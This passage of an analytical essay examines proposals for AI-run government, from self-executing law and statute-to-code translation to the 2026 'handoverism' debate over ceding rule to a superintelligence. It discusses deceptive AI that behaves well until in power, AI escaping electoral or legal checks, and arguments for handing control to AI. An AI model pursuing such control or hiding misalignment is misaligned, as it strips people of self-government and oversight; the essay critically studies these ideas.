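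Tagiew models this as a game in which a landlord decides whether to accept a tenant without knowing if the tenant will stay solvent. Suppose the landlord would make €6,000 from a tenant who keeps paying and lose €18,000 on one who goes bankrupt. Letting the flat is profitable on average only if the chance of bankruptcy is below 25%. If faster evictions halved the loss to €9,000, the limit would rise to 40%, and more people with poor credit could find a home.

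Large landlords can spread the risk over many flats, but a landlord with only one may turn away anyone whose finances look doubtful. Insurance does not help much, because insurers cover only tenants with clear proof of income and good credit scores. Young workers with low scores therefore get fewer offers, and large landlords can charge them more. Tagiew solves for the game's equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own, and finds that a rule meant to protect tenants can make it harder for some of them to rent.

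A program following Tagiew's procedure might compare faster evictions with compulsory insurance against unpaid rent, which he suggests. It would look for studies of both, check its model against records of rents and arrears, and run experiments or simulations if the records were inadequate. After adopting a rule, the program could adjust the rule as the economy changed, for example by allowing tenants more time during a recession. If the rule were also self-executing, a program might cancel the tenancy and disable an electronic lock once the permitted period had passed.

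### Narrow AI for two branches, general AI for the third

Tagiew expected narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, to be able to fully automate the legislature and the judiciary in the near future. Lawmaking in his design combines a search with predictions, and he thought none of its steps required general AI, which could handle almost any intellectual task. He considered judging even easier to automate because the rules would apply themselves. But he thought narrow AI could not fully automate the executive, which has to respond to crises that nobody planned for, such as COVID-19. He left government by general AI out of his study and called it highly controversial.

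This division was doubtful even in 2020, because the pandemic also surprised the people who made and interpreted the law. England's first lockdown rules were new legislation that a minister made in March, before Parliament had voted on them. Judges then had to work out how to apply such rules to situations nobody had considered. A legislature that could only search for rules in areas with good data would have been little help.

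Progress since then has made the division less useful. A general-purpose language model can now draft legislation, judge a dispute or plan the response to an emergency. Wang and colleagues used one model for all the public institutions in a small simulated town, where a company employed three workers. At intervals, the model reviewed the workers' lawsuits, especially those that had failed because no law applied, and wrote or changed laws in response. It also ruled on the cases and set the penalties. The town started with no laws and reached an average worker-welfare score of 67.5, compared with 58.8 in a version that never had any. The researchers ran each version only six times and the scores varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

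The town with four inhabitants shows that one general model can perform a simple version of all three functions, which Tagiew had treated as separate technical problems. It is weak evidence that AI could run a health ministry during a pandemic. A government that wanted Tagiew's system today would probably build it on general-purpose models, which read and write law better than the narrow tools he described. The controversy he set aside would then apply to the legislature and the courts as well as the executive.

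### Who supplies the objective?

SAITA's goal is to reduce waiting times at the junction, but people can disagree about how to measure them. If the system counts only drivers' time, it can improve its score by making people on the 23 walkways wait longer. If it counts everyone's time equally, a full tram should take priority over a lorry carrying urgent medical supplies. Whoever writes the formula decides how to weigh these waits before SAITA makes its first rule.

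Harder subjects require more of these choices. Solum's prison system has to reduce violence, improve health, rehabilitate prisoners and deter crime. Keeping everyone in solitary confinement might reduce violence but ruin prisoners' mental health, so the system needs a relative weight for each goal. His climate system relies on cost-benefit analysis, whose result can depend heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less future harm counts than present harm. Damage of $100 billion a century from now is worth about $37 billion today at a rate of 1% a year, but only about $760 million at 5%. Economists and philosophers have argued about the right rate for decades, and better emissions data would not settle the question.

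Solum considers the related objection that a learning system would weigh costs and benefits and neglect what people deserve or how burdens are shared. He replies that critics say the same about human regulators, and that if the neural networks in human brains can support a sense of justice, artificial ones might acquire it too. This is more plausible now than in 2019 because today's language models can discuss fairness at length. But a system that understands fairness may still not act on it if its developers reward it only for shorter queues.

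In the eviction example, the choice of objective alone could decide the outcome, even with the same data and predictions. A search designed to increase the number of flats on offer would tend to lead to quick evictions, while one designed to minimise homelessness would be more likely to lead to long delays or compulsory insurance.

Tagiew says that the preferences could come from a dictator, an elite or the people, and that his design works in each case. He doubts that existing democracies follow the people's preferences well, citing a study of the United States in which adopted policies tracked the preferences of economic elites and had no significant correlation with those of ordinary citizens. He thinks the engineers of his system might replace these elites, take orders from them or merge with them.

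He does discuss choosing officials at random as one way to get preferences from the public. A small minority would be very unlikely to take over under this system. In his example, 50,000 people in a population of one million want a dictatorship, and the chance that they would get at least half the seats in a random parliament of 22 is about two in a billion. The random parliament would still have to turn its members' views into something a program could optimise, and the engineers who helped it do so would have considerable influence.

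A formula that leaves something out also gives people a reason to exploit the gap. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the company tried to make as much money as it could. Each time the legislature closed one loophole, the company found another way to exploit its workers, for example by spending less on safety. The legislature could respond because the workers sued and its job was to protect their interests. If its only objective had been to raise the average wage, it would have had no reason to address safety.

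### The DAO theft

A good objective may still lead to bad rules if the code fails to express what its writers meant. Tagiew cites the best-known example, the attack on The DAO, as a case of a harmful bug. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared record that many computers maintain and none can alter alone. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016. *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) quotes the fund's terms, under which no explanation of the fund could change or add to its code.

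In June an attacker took 3,641,694 ether (Ethereum's currency), then worth about $60 million. The fund allowed investors to split off and take their share, but it paid them before it updated their balance. *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) compares this to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account. The attacker repeated the request before the deduction went through and was paid each time.

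These payments were valid under the code. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the ether had been "rightfully claimed" under the contract and that taking it back would be seizure. The argument has some basis in the contract's terms. The DAO had no judge to reject it and no manager with clear authority to reverse the payments.

The people who ran Ethereum therefore had to step in from outside. The fund's rules gave them some time by preventing the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about 27 days, as Ethereum's creator explained on the day of the attack (Buterin, 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*). On 20 July they changed the shared record itself, moving about 12 million ether, including money that friendly hackers had removed for safekeeping, into a contract from which investors could get it back. Buterin (2016, *Hard Fork Completed*) reported that roughly 85% of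 the miners, whose computers maintained the record, had adopted the new version. Others kept the old one, where the attacker's payments still stood, and it survives as a much smaller currency.

Tagiew's main protection against such failures is to predict them and block the contract in advance. That might have worked here, but people had predicted the danger and the fund went ahead anyway. Sirer and two colleagues publicly called for a moratorium about three weeks before the attack, and another colleague had warned of this type of flaw in 2014. A system like SAITA could correct the rule for the next investor, but that would not settle whether the attacker should keep the money. The same system would have to decide that as a judge, ruling on whether to hold someone to its own drafting error.

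### Turning statutes into code

The DAO's rules were code from the start. A state that wanted self-executing law would have to translate into code many thousands of pages written for people to interpret.

Programmers disagree about how to enforce even a speed limit. In an experiment described by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, 52 programmers wrote software to enforce the same speed limit on data from a single commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The law did not specify whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds, so each programmer had to decide.

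Governments have had more success with rules that are mostly arithmetic. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began a programme for writing law and code together in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be suitable for digital use since that year. The French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in a programming language designed for the purpose. The language, described in *Catala* (2021), keeps each legal paragraph next to its code so that a lawyer can compare the two.

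AI can now do much of the work of translating law into code, with uneven results. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, used GPT-5.1 to turn Dutch planning law into code and compared the results with the government's own versions, which tell people whether they need a permit. The AI versions gave the same answer in 51–53% of test scenarios on average. When Graus took the best of five attempts for each program, a third of the programs matched the official version in every scenario. One program about wind-turbine noise had nearly the same structure as the official version but agreed with it only 30% of the time, so an official who only looked it over might well have approved it.

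These figures probably understate what AI can do today, because Graus turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and counted rare situations as heavily as common ones, and stronger models have appeared since. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) found that language models struggled to write accurate tax software directly from the legal text, but did much better as a team in which some agents tested the work of others.

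A more capable translator will not help where the law has more than one reasonable meaning. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine AI translations of ten provisions of EU law and found that some of their disagreements matched real disputes among legal scholars. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites work on Italy's electoral law in which the 2022 votes elected different deputies depending on how the same text was read.

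Bae also tested how well a careful translation of law into code matches practice. Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized companies, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae coded the rules and compared the results with 10,901 of these statements. Agreement was 83–86% at first and rose to 89–90% after Bae added one temporary provision outside the main text of the law. On one disputed clause, the companies' statements supported Bae's reading in 130 of 189 cases. The companies may have been wrong in some of the other 59, but a self-executing law would have imposed one reading on all 189.

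Some legal phrases are vague on purpose. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures each year, and insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Bae concluded that nobody could encode this judgement. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests, more optimistically, that software could check the structure of an argument about a vague standard, such as whether a court balancing several rights had discussed all of them. The court would still have to decide how much each right should count.

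### Exceptions

Judges can make an exception when applying a general rule to unusual circumstances would be unfair, a practice Aristotle called equity. Solum accepts that a system following fixed rules may be too rigid to do this, but he thinks a learning system might manage it. He suspects that human regulators don't make such exceptions very well, and thinks the objection about rigidity would disappear if a learning system matched them.

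Tagiew's design has more trouble with equity. Suppose a bank freezes a tenant's account by mistake and she misses two months' rent. A self-executing eviction rule would lock her out unless its drafters had thought of bank errors. They could add an exception for those, but someone else will miss the rent because of a hospital stay or a cyberattack. The usual solution is a general hardship clause, but a person or a language model has to interpret it, so the law is no longer fully self-executing.

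Language models have strengthened Solum's reply. A model can read the tenant's explanation, consider what the rule was for and propose an exception that no programmer foresaw. It might still propose the wrong exceptions, because it would judge them by its objective. A driver might run SAITA's most expensive stop sign to get a bleeding passenger to hospital, and block the junction for ten minutes. If SAITA had learned only to reduce waiting times, it would have more reason to excuse a driver whose violation happened to clear a jam. Human judges can appeal to values that the legislature forgot to mention, but SAITA could do so only if its developers had given it those values or it had acquired them in training.

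Another option is to let people take hard cases out of the system. Gulyamov's *Automating the Judicial System* proposes AI for all three branches, including a "judge-simulator" that predicts the outcome of each dispute. Either party can demand a human judge, who may depart from the simulator's decision but must explain why it was wrong. If the law has a gap, the case goes to the Supreme Court and, if necessary, to an online parliament in which every citizen can take part. Gulyamov would also guarantee human judges the right to decide family, criminal and religious matters.

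The weak point of this route is its treatment of people who lose. Gulyamov would hold them accountable for failing to substantiate their claims, which could discourage people with good cases as well as bad ones. In another version of the simulated town, Wang and colleagues made workers pay to sue and counted the time as absence from work. The workers spent more of their time at their jobs, and their average welfare score was 69.6 instead of 74.7, though these scores also varied widely between runs. Keeping complaints cheap is particularly important for an AI legislature, because the one in the town found gaps in its laws by reading the workers' lawsuits. It would have found far fewer if workers could not afford to sue.

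## Designs that hand government to a superhuman AI

In Solum's and Tagiew's designs, people choose the goals of government and a machine works out the rules. Some writers would let a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every task, choose the goals as well. They suspect it would govern better than voters and politicians do.

### A case against democracy that rejects AI rule

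In *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions* (2021), Ognjen Arandjelovic, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, connected AI with doubts about voters that long predate it. Arandjelovic thought researchers should stop asking how AI can protect democracy and look for ways to use it to replace democracy with something better.

Following Aristotle, he holds that democracies soon become oligarchies in practice, because a powerful few shape what everyone else thinks. He takes campaign spending as evidence, since nobody would pay so much for advertising that did not work. Politicians also treat office as a career, so they avoid telling voters that a policy is too complex for them to judge. He cites a 2009 survey in which only about 13–14% of people believed politicians tell the truth.

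His main complaint is that most people know too little about history, economics, statistics and natural science to make good political decisions. He thinks better schools would not solve this, because voters would need a deep understanding of many fields. He points out that nobody suggests approving new drugs by popular vote. This comparison only partly supports him, because experts decide whether a drug works, but an elected legislature decides how much risk is acceptable and can replace the experts.

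Arandjelovic would replace democracy with a mixed constitution. Voters would decide some matters, bodies of especially able people would decide others, and randomly selected bodies might also decide some. He does not specify which body would decide which matters, or who would judge ability. The public would keep free speech, a right to education and a power, similar to Switzerland's popular initiatives, to call a referendum that suspends the normal government. He insists that any acceptable government must get its legitimacy from the people it governs.

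He wants the change to come peacefully, through persuasion. People would first have to accept that a smaller political role does not make someone less valuable, as they already accept with children, who cannot vote. AI could help through games in which a player works with and against AI politicians in parliaments with different rules, or sees how a simulated public reacts to a decision. He expects such tools only to make persuasion more convenient and engaging.

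Despite his low opinion of voters, Arandjelovic firmly rejects letting AI make legislative decisions, at least while it is not sentient. He argues that politics involves value judgements that nobody can formalise, partly because people's beliefs are inconsistent. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. It shows that when there are three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking can always satisfy a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. Majority voting, for example, can go round in a circle:

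| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Parks | Roads | Schools |
| Voter B | Roads | Schools | Parks |
| Voter C | Schools | Parks | Roads |

Two of the three voters prefer parks to roads, two prefer roads to schools, and two prefer schools to parks, so a majority would prefer a different option whichever one the government funds.

The theorem is a poor reason to prefer human legislators, because they face the same voters with the same rankings. The point about formalising values has also weakened since 2021, because language models can now discuss values that nobody has put into a formula. Someone who accepts Arandjelovic's complaint about voters but not his objection to AI lawmakers could reasonably conclude that a superhuman AI, rather than a council of experts, should govern.

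### Handover and succession

By autumn 2026, people in the AI industry were openly debating that conclusion under the name "handoverism". The essayist Scott Alexander defended a version of it that October in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh's post *AI* (2026), Alexander distinguishes two views that critics often confuse. Successionists want AI to succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if humans suffer for it. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from doing serious harm, opposes successionism.

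A few people hold the successionist view. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) gives the example of Ginevra Davis, who describes humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Handoverists are more likely to mention the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where benevolent AIs called Minds run a society without scarcity. Humans survive and live well in the Minds' care, but they no longer govern themselves in any important sense.

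### Alexander's five designs

Parekh lists Alexander's five designs from least AI control to most: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh describes only the last, so the accounts below of the other four are inferences from what their names usually refer to and may differ from Alexander's own versions.

**Kemalist AI.** Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic on secular principles. After his death, the army saw itself as their guardian and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. A Kemalist AI would probably leave ordinary government to people and step in only if they broke one of a few basic rules. A constitutional court can similarly strike down laws, but it depends on others to enforce its rulings, whereas this AI might enforce its own. The design works only if the AI interprets the basic rules as people intended and does not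 keep adding to them. The Turkish army decided for itself when the republic was in danger, and the officers who took power in 1960 had the prime minister tried and hanged.

The name could also refer to Atatürk himself, who ran a one-party state while he built new institutions. On that reading, the AI would rule for a limited time and then step aside. It would have much more power at first, which fits poorly with the design's place at the weak end of the list.

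**President Claude.** As president, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, would presumably lead the executive while a human legislature passed laws and human judges decided cases. Voters could refuse to re-elect it and legislators could impeach it. For these checks to work, Claude would have to obey laws and rulings it considered mistaken. It would also have to hold back when campaigning, because a superhumanly persuasive candidate might win every election without breaking any rules.

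In a **Parliament of Angels**, several AIs would make the law together. The name may allude to James Madison's remark that people would need no government if they were angels. Humans could keep the executive and the courts, and they might choose the AI members, perhaps one for each region or group of voters. The members would need to be good legislators and different from one another, because copies of one model might make the same mistakes and vote the same way, in which case 100 members would provide little more scrutiny than one.

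**Night Watchman.** A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts and does little else. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended such a state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A superintelligence with this job might prevent wars, stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and leave people to organise the rest of their lives.

Like Solum's traffic authority, the Night Watchman would hold legislative, executive and judicial power within a limited field. But its decisions would be much harder to overturn, because no army or court could resist it. People would also depend on it to stay within that field. For example, if it decided that air pollution was a form of violence, it could start to regulate factories, cars and farms without claiming any new power.

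**God.** In a passage Teslo quotes, Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would prefer to let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks he favours this design, though she is not certain she has understood him correctly.

| | Functions the AI would hold | What humans would keep | Choice and removal | Full delegation? |
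|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Judicial and executive, only to defend basic rules | Ordinary government | People would write the rules, but removal could be difficult | No |
| President Claude | Executive | Legislature and courts | Election and impeachment | No |
| Parliament of Angels | Legislative | Probably the executive and courts | Perhaps appointment by voters or regions | No, unless the AIs took the other functions and acted as one system |
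| Night Watchman | All three, over violence, theft and fraud | Everything outside that field | People would choose it once, with no obvious way to remove it | No, because its field is limited |
| God | All three, over everything | Whatever the AI left to them | People would approve it beforehand, with no later vote | Yes |

Of the five designs, only God clearly delegates all of government to the AI. The other four give the AI less power, but those limits might not hold. If President Claude were much more capable than the rest of the government combined, it would leave office after losing an election only because it chose to. People would then be protected more by the AI's restraint than by the formal limits on its role.

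### How could people know that the AI was aligned?

Alexander's argument for an AI God holds only if the AI is fully aligned and people find this out before they give it control. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever satisfy this condition.

Suppose half of all candidate AIs are fully aligned, and the tests pass every aligned one but also 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, 500 aligned and 25 misaligned systems would pass, so nearly one in 20 approved AIs would be misaligned. Most governments would accept that risk for software that sorts letters, because they could correct its mistakes, but it is far harder to accept for an AI that nobody could overrule.

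The real error rate could also be much higher than 5%. An AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it was in charge, and a superintelligence would probably be better at passing tests than people were at designing them. Handoverists could reply that by then people would have other AIs to help with the testing. This would help only if people had good reason to trust those AIs.

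Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a similar problem on a smaller scale, that of managing AI risk rather than governing. It describes a strategy in which AIs do nearly all the work of developing their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. It recommends using systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety work, presumably because people can understand and check them more easily. Applied to government, the same caution would favour the least capable AI that could govern, whereas Alexander's God is the most capable one imaginable.

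### The argument from self-driving cars

Handoverists, who want to hand government to a superhuman AI, believe the reward would justify the risk. Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that handoverists compare government to driving. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people have a good reason to drive much less, or not at all. Similarly, if AI could demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, handoverists think refusing it control would be irrational, and perhaps unethical.

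The comparison with self-driving cars is a good argument for giving AI tasks with an agreed goal and measurable results. Almost everyone wants fewer road deaths, and governments can count them. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. The God design would let the AI choose the destination too, and a record of safe driving is little evidence that it would choose well. The comparison works better for President Claude, who would carry out laws that people had made.

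### Teslo and Zhou against handover

Teslo's strongest objection is that even under a benevolent AI, people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She was replying to an employee of a leading AI company, who had told her that he saw no alternative to rule by an AI once superintelligence existed. He did not prefer this outcome, but he feared extinction more. Teslo cannot see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to such an arrangement. She also finds no good account of how people would remain useful to one another.

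A benevolent AI could answer part of Teslo's objection by holding elections and obeying the results, but voters would then have the final say over the law, and the design would no longer be God. If the AI obeyed the results only when it agreed with them, the elections would be closer to opinion polls. The objection is therefore difficult to answer without giving up full delegation, although a person who cared only about health, safety and comfort might not share it.

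Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, goes further and denies that an AI could be fully aligned. In his view, every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. He rejects the idea that anyone has a "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If Zhou is right, the AI would have no single set of human wishes to follow and would have to side with some people against others. A permanent settlement would then leave some people on the losing side for good, and they would be right to resist it.

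Two religious communities might each claim sole possession of the same holy site. An AI could give it to one of them, divide it or close it, but whichever it chose, at least one community would consider the decision a defeat. The losing side can campaign to change a human government's decision, but it might have no hope of changing one made by an AI that had already arranged the world as it saw fit.

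Zhou's argument shows that "fully aligned" is an incomplete description unless it specifies whose wishes the AI follows when people's wishes conflict, a choice Alexander's prompt leaves to the AI. The argument does not prove that people would treat the losers better than an AI would, because human governments also create losers, and some minorities lose for centuries.

Zhou also complains that he keeps seeing slides, videos and emails in Claude's recognisable style, and he fears that people are losing their individual voices. This is weak evidence about government, since the people who sent them chose to use Claude and could stop. But his worry extends beyond government, because he does not want to outsource his own mind or his society's. He wrote his essay, which says "I do not consent", partly to put that refusal on record.

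### Is there a better plan?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes handover, but he thinks its opponents have not found a workable alternative. As far as he can tell, every other proposal leads to something worse or would not last long, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He believes most AI companies realise how unpopular handover is but have no better solution, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that someone will find one.

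*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives one reason the alternatives could be unstable. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. In the post's scenario, DARPA, the US military's research agency, develops the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. Whoever controls the AI can defeat any opposition, so a president who tried to stop the programme head might fail. The likely result is a global dictatorship, even if the AI is aligned and a democracy built it.

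An aligned AI that obeys one person could make that person a dictator, which is a problem for people who want humans to stay in control. A handoverist could argue that an AI with good values of its own would be a safer ruler than a general or chief executive who commanded an obedient one. This may be the best argument for handover, because it does not require the AI to be perfect. However, it depends on the assumption that power will end up in one place, and opponents have suggested several ways to prevent that.

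The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to retain control with the help of AI. According to Mowshowitz, Barak would use AI systems to monitor others and keep the aligned ones ahead, so that no misaligned one became powerful enough to endanger the world. This would require limiting the speed of AI progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a limit. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type but thinks it confirms that there is no real plan.

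Parekh expects billions of AIs to work for the world's eight billion people, rather than one or two AIs to run everything. If power were spread that widely, nobody would need to choose between an AI ruler and a human dictator. But the forum post assumes that the first superintelligence would be stronger than all its opponents combined, and billions of weaker assistants might not change that. The disagreement depends largely on how far the leading AI could get ahead of the rest.

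Not building superintelligence would avoid the choice, but companies would have to stop while their competitors might continue. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that organisations have prospered by committing themselves to AI and tend to give more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. Redwood Research expects companies that refuse to defer to AI to become less competitive. The handover could therefore happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it, much as Solum's trustee ended up signing whatever her program prepared.

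Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed the more modest step of giving governments reports on how far companies have automated AI development. These reports would not stop a handover, but they could show officials that one was under way while people still did enough of the work to intervene.

Mowshowitz's challenge is serious, since objecting to a bad outcome does not prevent it. But handover may not be good even if there is no good alternative, and the lack of one gives little reason to choose a particular kind of handover. For example, people who fear a human dictator could support a Night Watchman to stop one from taking power, without letting the AI arrange the rest of the world.

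### Views inside Anthropic

The dispute became a conflict between companies on 25 November, when Axios published Mills's article. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, she reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also described an old company slide, revealed in litigation, whose "vision for a better world" was a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

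Mills connected this view with public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei:

- In February 2026 he said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.
- That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans.
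- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

These remarks involve much less than full delegation. An AI that chooses a patient's treatment or runs a laboratory does not necessarily hold public power. An autonomous weapon would perform a very dangerous part of the executive function. The economy in the essay comes closest to government, because much of a legislature's work is deciding who gets what through taxes and benefits. But Amodei presented it as one possibility and suggested that the AI might derive its choices from human values. Mills also noted that Amodei wants people to keep control of many decisions, including some that an AI would make better.

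Executives at Anthropic's rivals had already begun to speak against handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay" with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but it had gone public only the week before, so both had commercial reasons to draw attention to an unpopular idea. Mowshowitz thinks the article's phrase "top AI executives" mostly stands for a line that often comes from OpenAI. He also finds Mills's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI to write software already lets it make some decisions.

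Amodei replied the same day. Amanda Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He also opposed giving up legitimacy or self-determination for greater efficiency or security. His position rejects the reasoning of the self-driving-car argument, at least for government, because it would keep authority with people even if an AI performed better. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, had separately rejected the idea that people in the field silently agree on handover.

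The denial did not convince everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argued on 5 December that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, may be an example. According to Parekh, he spoke of expecting a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. But people can expect a handover without wanting one, as the employee Teslo met shows.

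Mowshowitz concluded that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted the company had fully approved. His reading of Amodei's own statements seems the more persuasive one. Amodei can consistently want AI to take over medical decisions and oppose an AI government. But his denial does not establish what his colleagues believe, which was the main subject of Mills's report.

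In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Garrison Lovely (2026) objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AI that could replace human labour, and nobody has held such a vote. He notes Amodei's suggestion in February that representative governments might have input into the document that sets out Claude's values, though Amodei said he would not do this today because legislatures are so slow. In September Amodei said he favoured some form of joint oversight by elected governments, which would take years to arrange. Lovely argues that a company could sincerely oppose an AI government and still build the technology that made one possible before voters had any say.

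### How many people support handover?

No one has a reliable figure for how many people in AI safety support some version of handover. The most widely repeated estimate is Teslo's. According to Parekh, she puts the share at 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the leading companies, and higher among people in core roles inside them. She bases this on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco. People who talk to a writer about handover may be unusually interested in it, so the true share could be well below 30%. It could also be higher if supporters were reluctant to admit to an unpopular opinion.

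The estimate has also changed meaning as others have repeated it. In Parekh's account, it covers both people who welcome a benevolent AI ruler and people who are resigned to one. Williams cites the same 30–40% as the share that "supports" handover, without distinguishing the two groups.

Other insiders give impressions without numbers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls handover a "silent consensus". He told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though people do not always think it is good. Williams considers it mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members in AI safety and at Anthropic. His earlier article, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), criticised the movement for its closeness to AI companies and its willingness to let AI decide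 humanity's future. He wants humanists to lead the opposition instead, and says that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public.

A useful survey would have to ask about particular designs, because a single question about "handover" would group together people with different views. Someone who would vote for the "President Claude" design might fight to prevent the "God" design, and someone who expects an AI to take control might be working to stop it.

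## The efficiency argument and its premises

Most people who favour AI government think it would simply work better than the human kind. Their reasons fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. The state exists to provide services such as order and coordination.
2. An AI can provide them faster, more cheaply, more consistently and with less corruption than people can.
3. The AI will keep pursuing the goals that people give it.
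4. Holding all three functions lets one system do even better, because it can revise a rule as soon as it sees the effects.
5. Nothing that people lose in the process outweighs these gains.

The premises come from different writers, some of whom oppose AI government. The first three could be true in a state where human officials used AI for most of the work but still made the final decisions. Only the fourth gives a reason to put the whole government into one system.

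### Is government a service?

Arandjelovic, who wants to replace democracy but rejects AI lawmakers, states the first premise most directly. Arandjelovic says that government should aim at "rule for the people" and considers democracy's usual slogan, rule by the people, beside the point. On this view, a government is rather like a water company, whose customers care whether they get clean water, but few of whom want to vote on how it is supplied.

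Scott Alexander's defence of handover seems to rely on a similar view. He would let a fully aligned AI arrange the world as it saw fit, which suggests that he judges a government mainly by how well people live under it.

This service-provider view has a lot in its favour. People already leave important decisions to unelected central banks and courts, and mostly judge them by results. The view also accounts for people whom existing governments fail. A tenant who has waited three years for a court to hear her case against a violent landlord might gladly give up some of her vote's influence for a hearing next week.

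The opposing view is that self-government has value in itself. Two countries could have identical laws, taxes and hospitals, but in one the citizens chose them and in the other a foreign governor imposed them. If government were only a service, people in the second country would have nothing to complain about, yet many people who lived under colonial rule wanted independence as well as better administration.

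Elon Musk has said that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios passage quoted by Mowshowitz. A Labrador with a good owner is well provided with food, medical care and protection, but few people would want to live like one. Teslo, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth because its stated goal is now to reduce human agency.

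An advocate of the service-provider view could reply that foreign governors usually served their own country, so their subjects had good reason to distrust them. A benevolent AI would have no home country to favour. That distrust explains part of the desire for independence, but not why an adult would resent a wise guardian for choosing her job and husband, even if both choices turned out well.

Treating the content of the service as settled is also a problem, because somebody has to decide how safe "safe housing" should be before anyone can provide it efficiently. Arandjelovic himself points out that science cannot determine how to trade the cost of building materials against the safety of future residents. He thinks making that judgment takes years of training that few people have. A democrat would reply that the residents should have a say because they would live with the risk.

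The first premise is therefore plausible but incomplete. The efficiency argument can still work with a weaker version of it, that services are the main purpose of government but not the only one. Any loss of self-government then counts against the proposal, and the fifth premise has to outweigh that loss.

### An AI hears a war-crimes appeal

*Evolving governance*, an undated newsletter post, argues enthusiastically for the second premise. It proposes an AI as the "ultimate legislator and executor", guided by short opinion polls that pop up on people's screens throughout the year. Committees of experts would work with the AI on each law. Young people and residents who are not citizens could also answer the polls, though their views would count for less. The post's main example is gun control in the United States, where polls show wide support for some measures that politicians have failed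 to pass. An AI could skip the bargaining and election cycles that hold up these measures.

Few people dispute that AI is cheap and fast. A model can read a long court file in minutes. Whether it decides as well as a person is harder to show. Researchers have tested the quality of its decisions most carefully in judging, because they can give the same file to an AI and to human judges.

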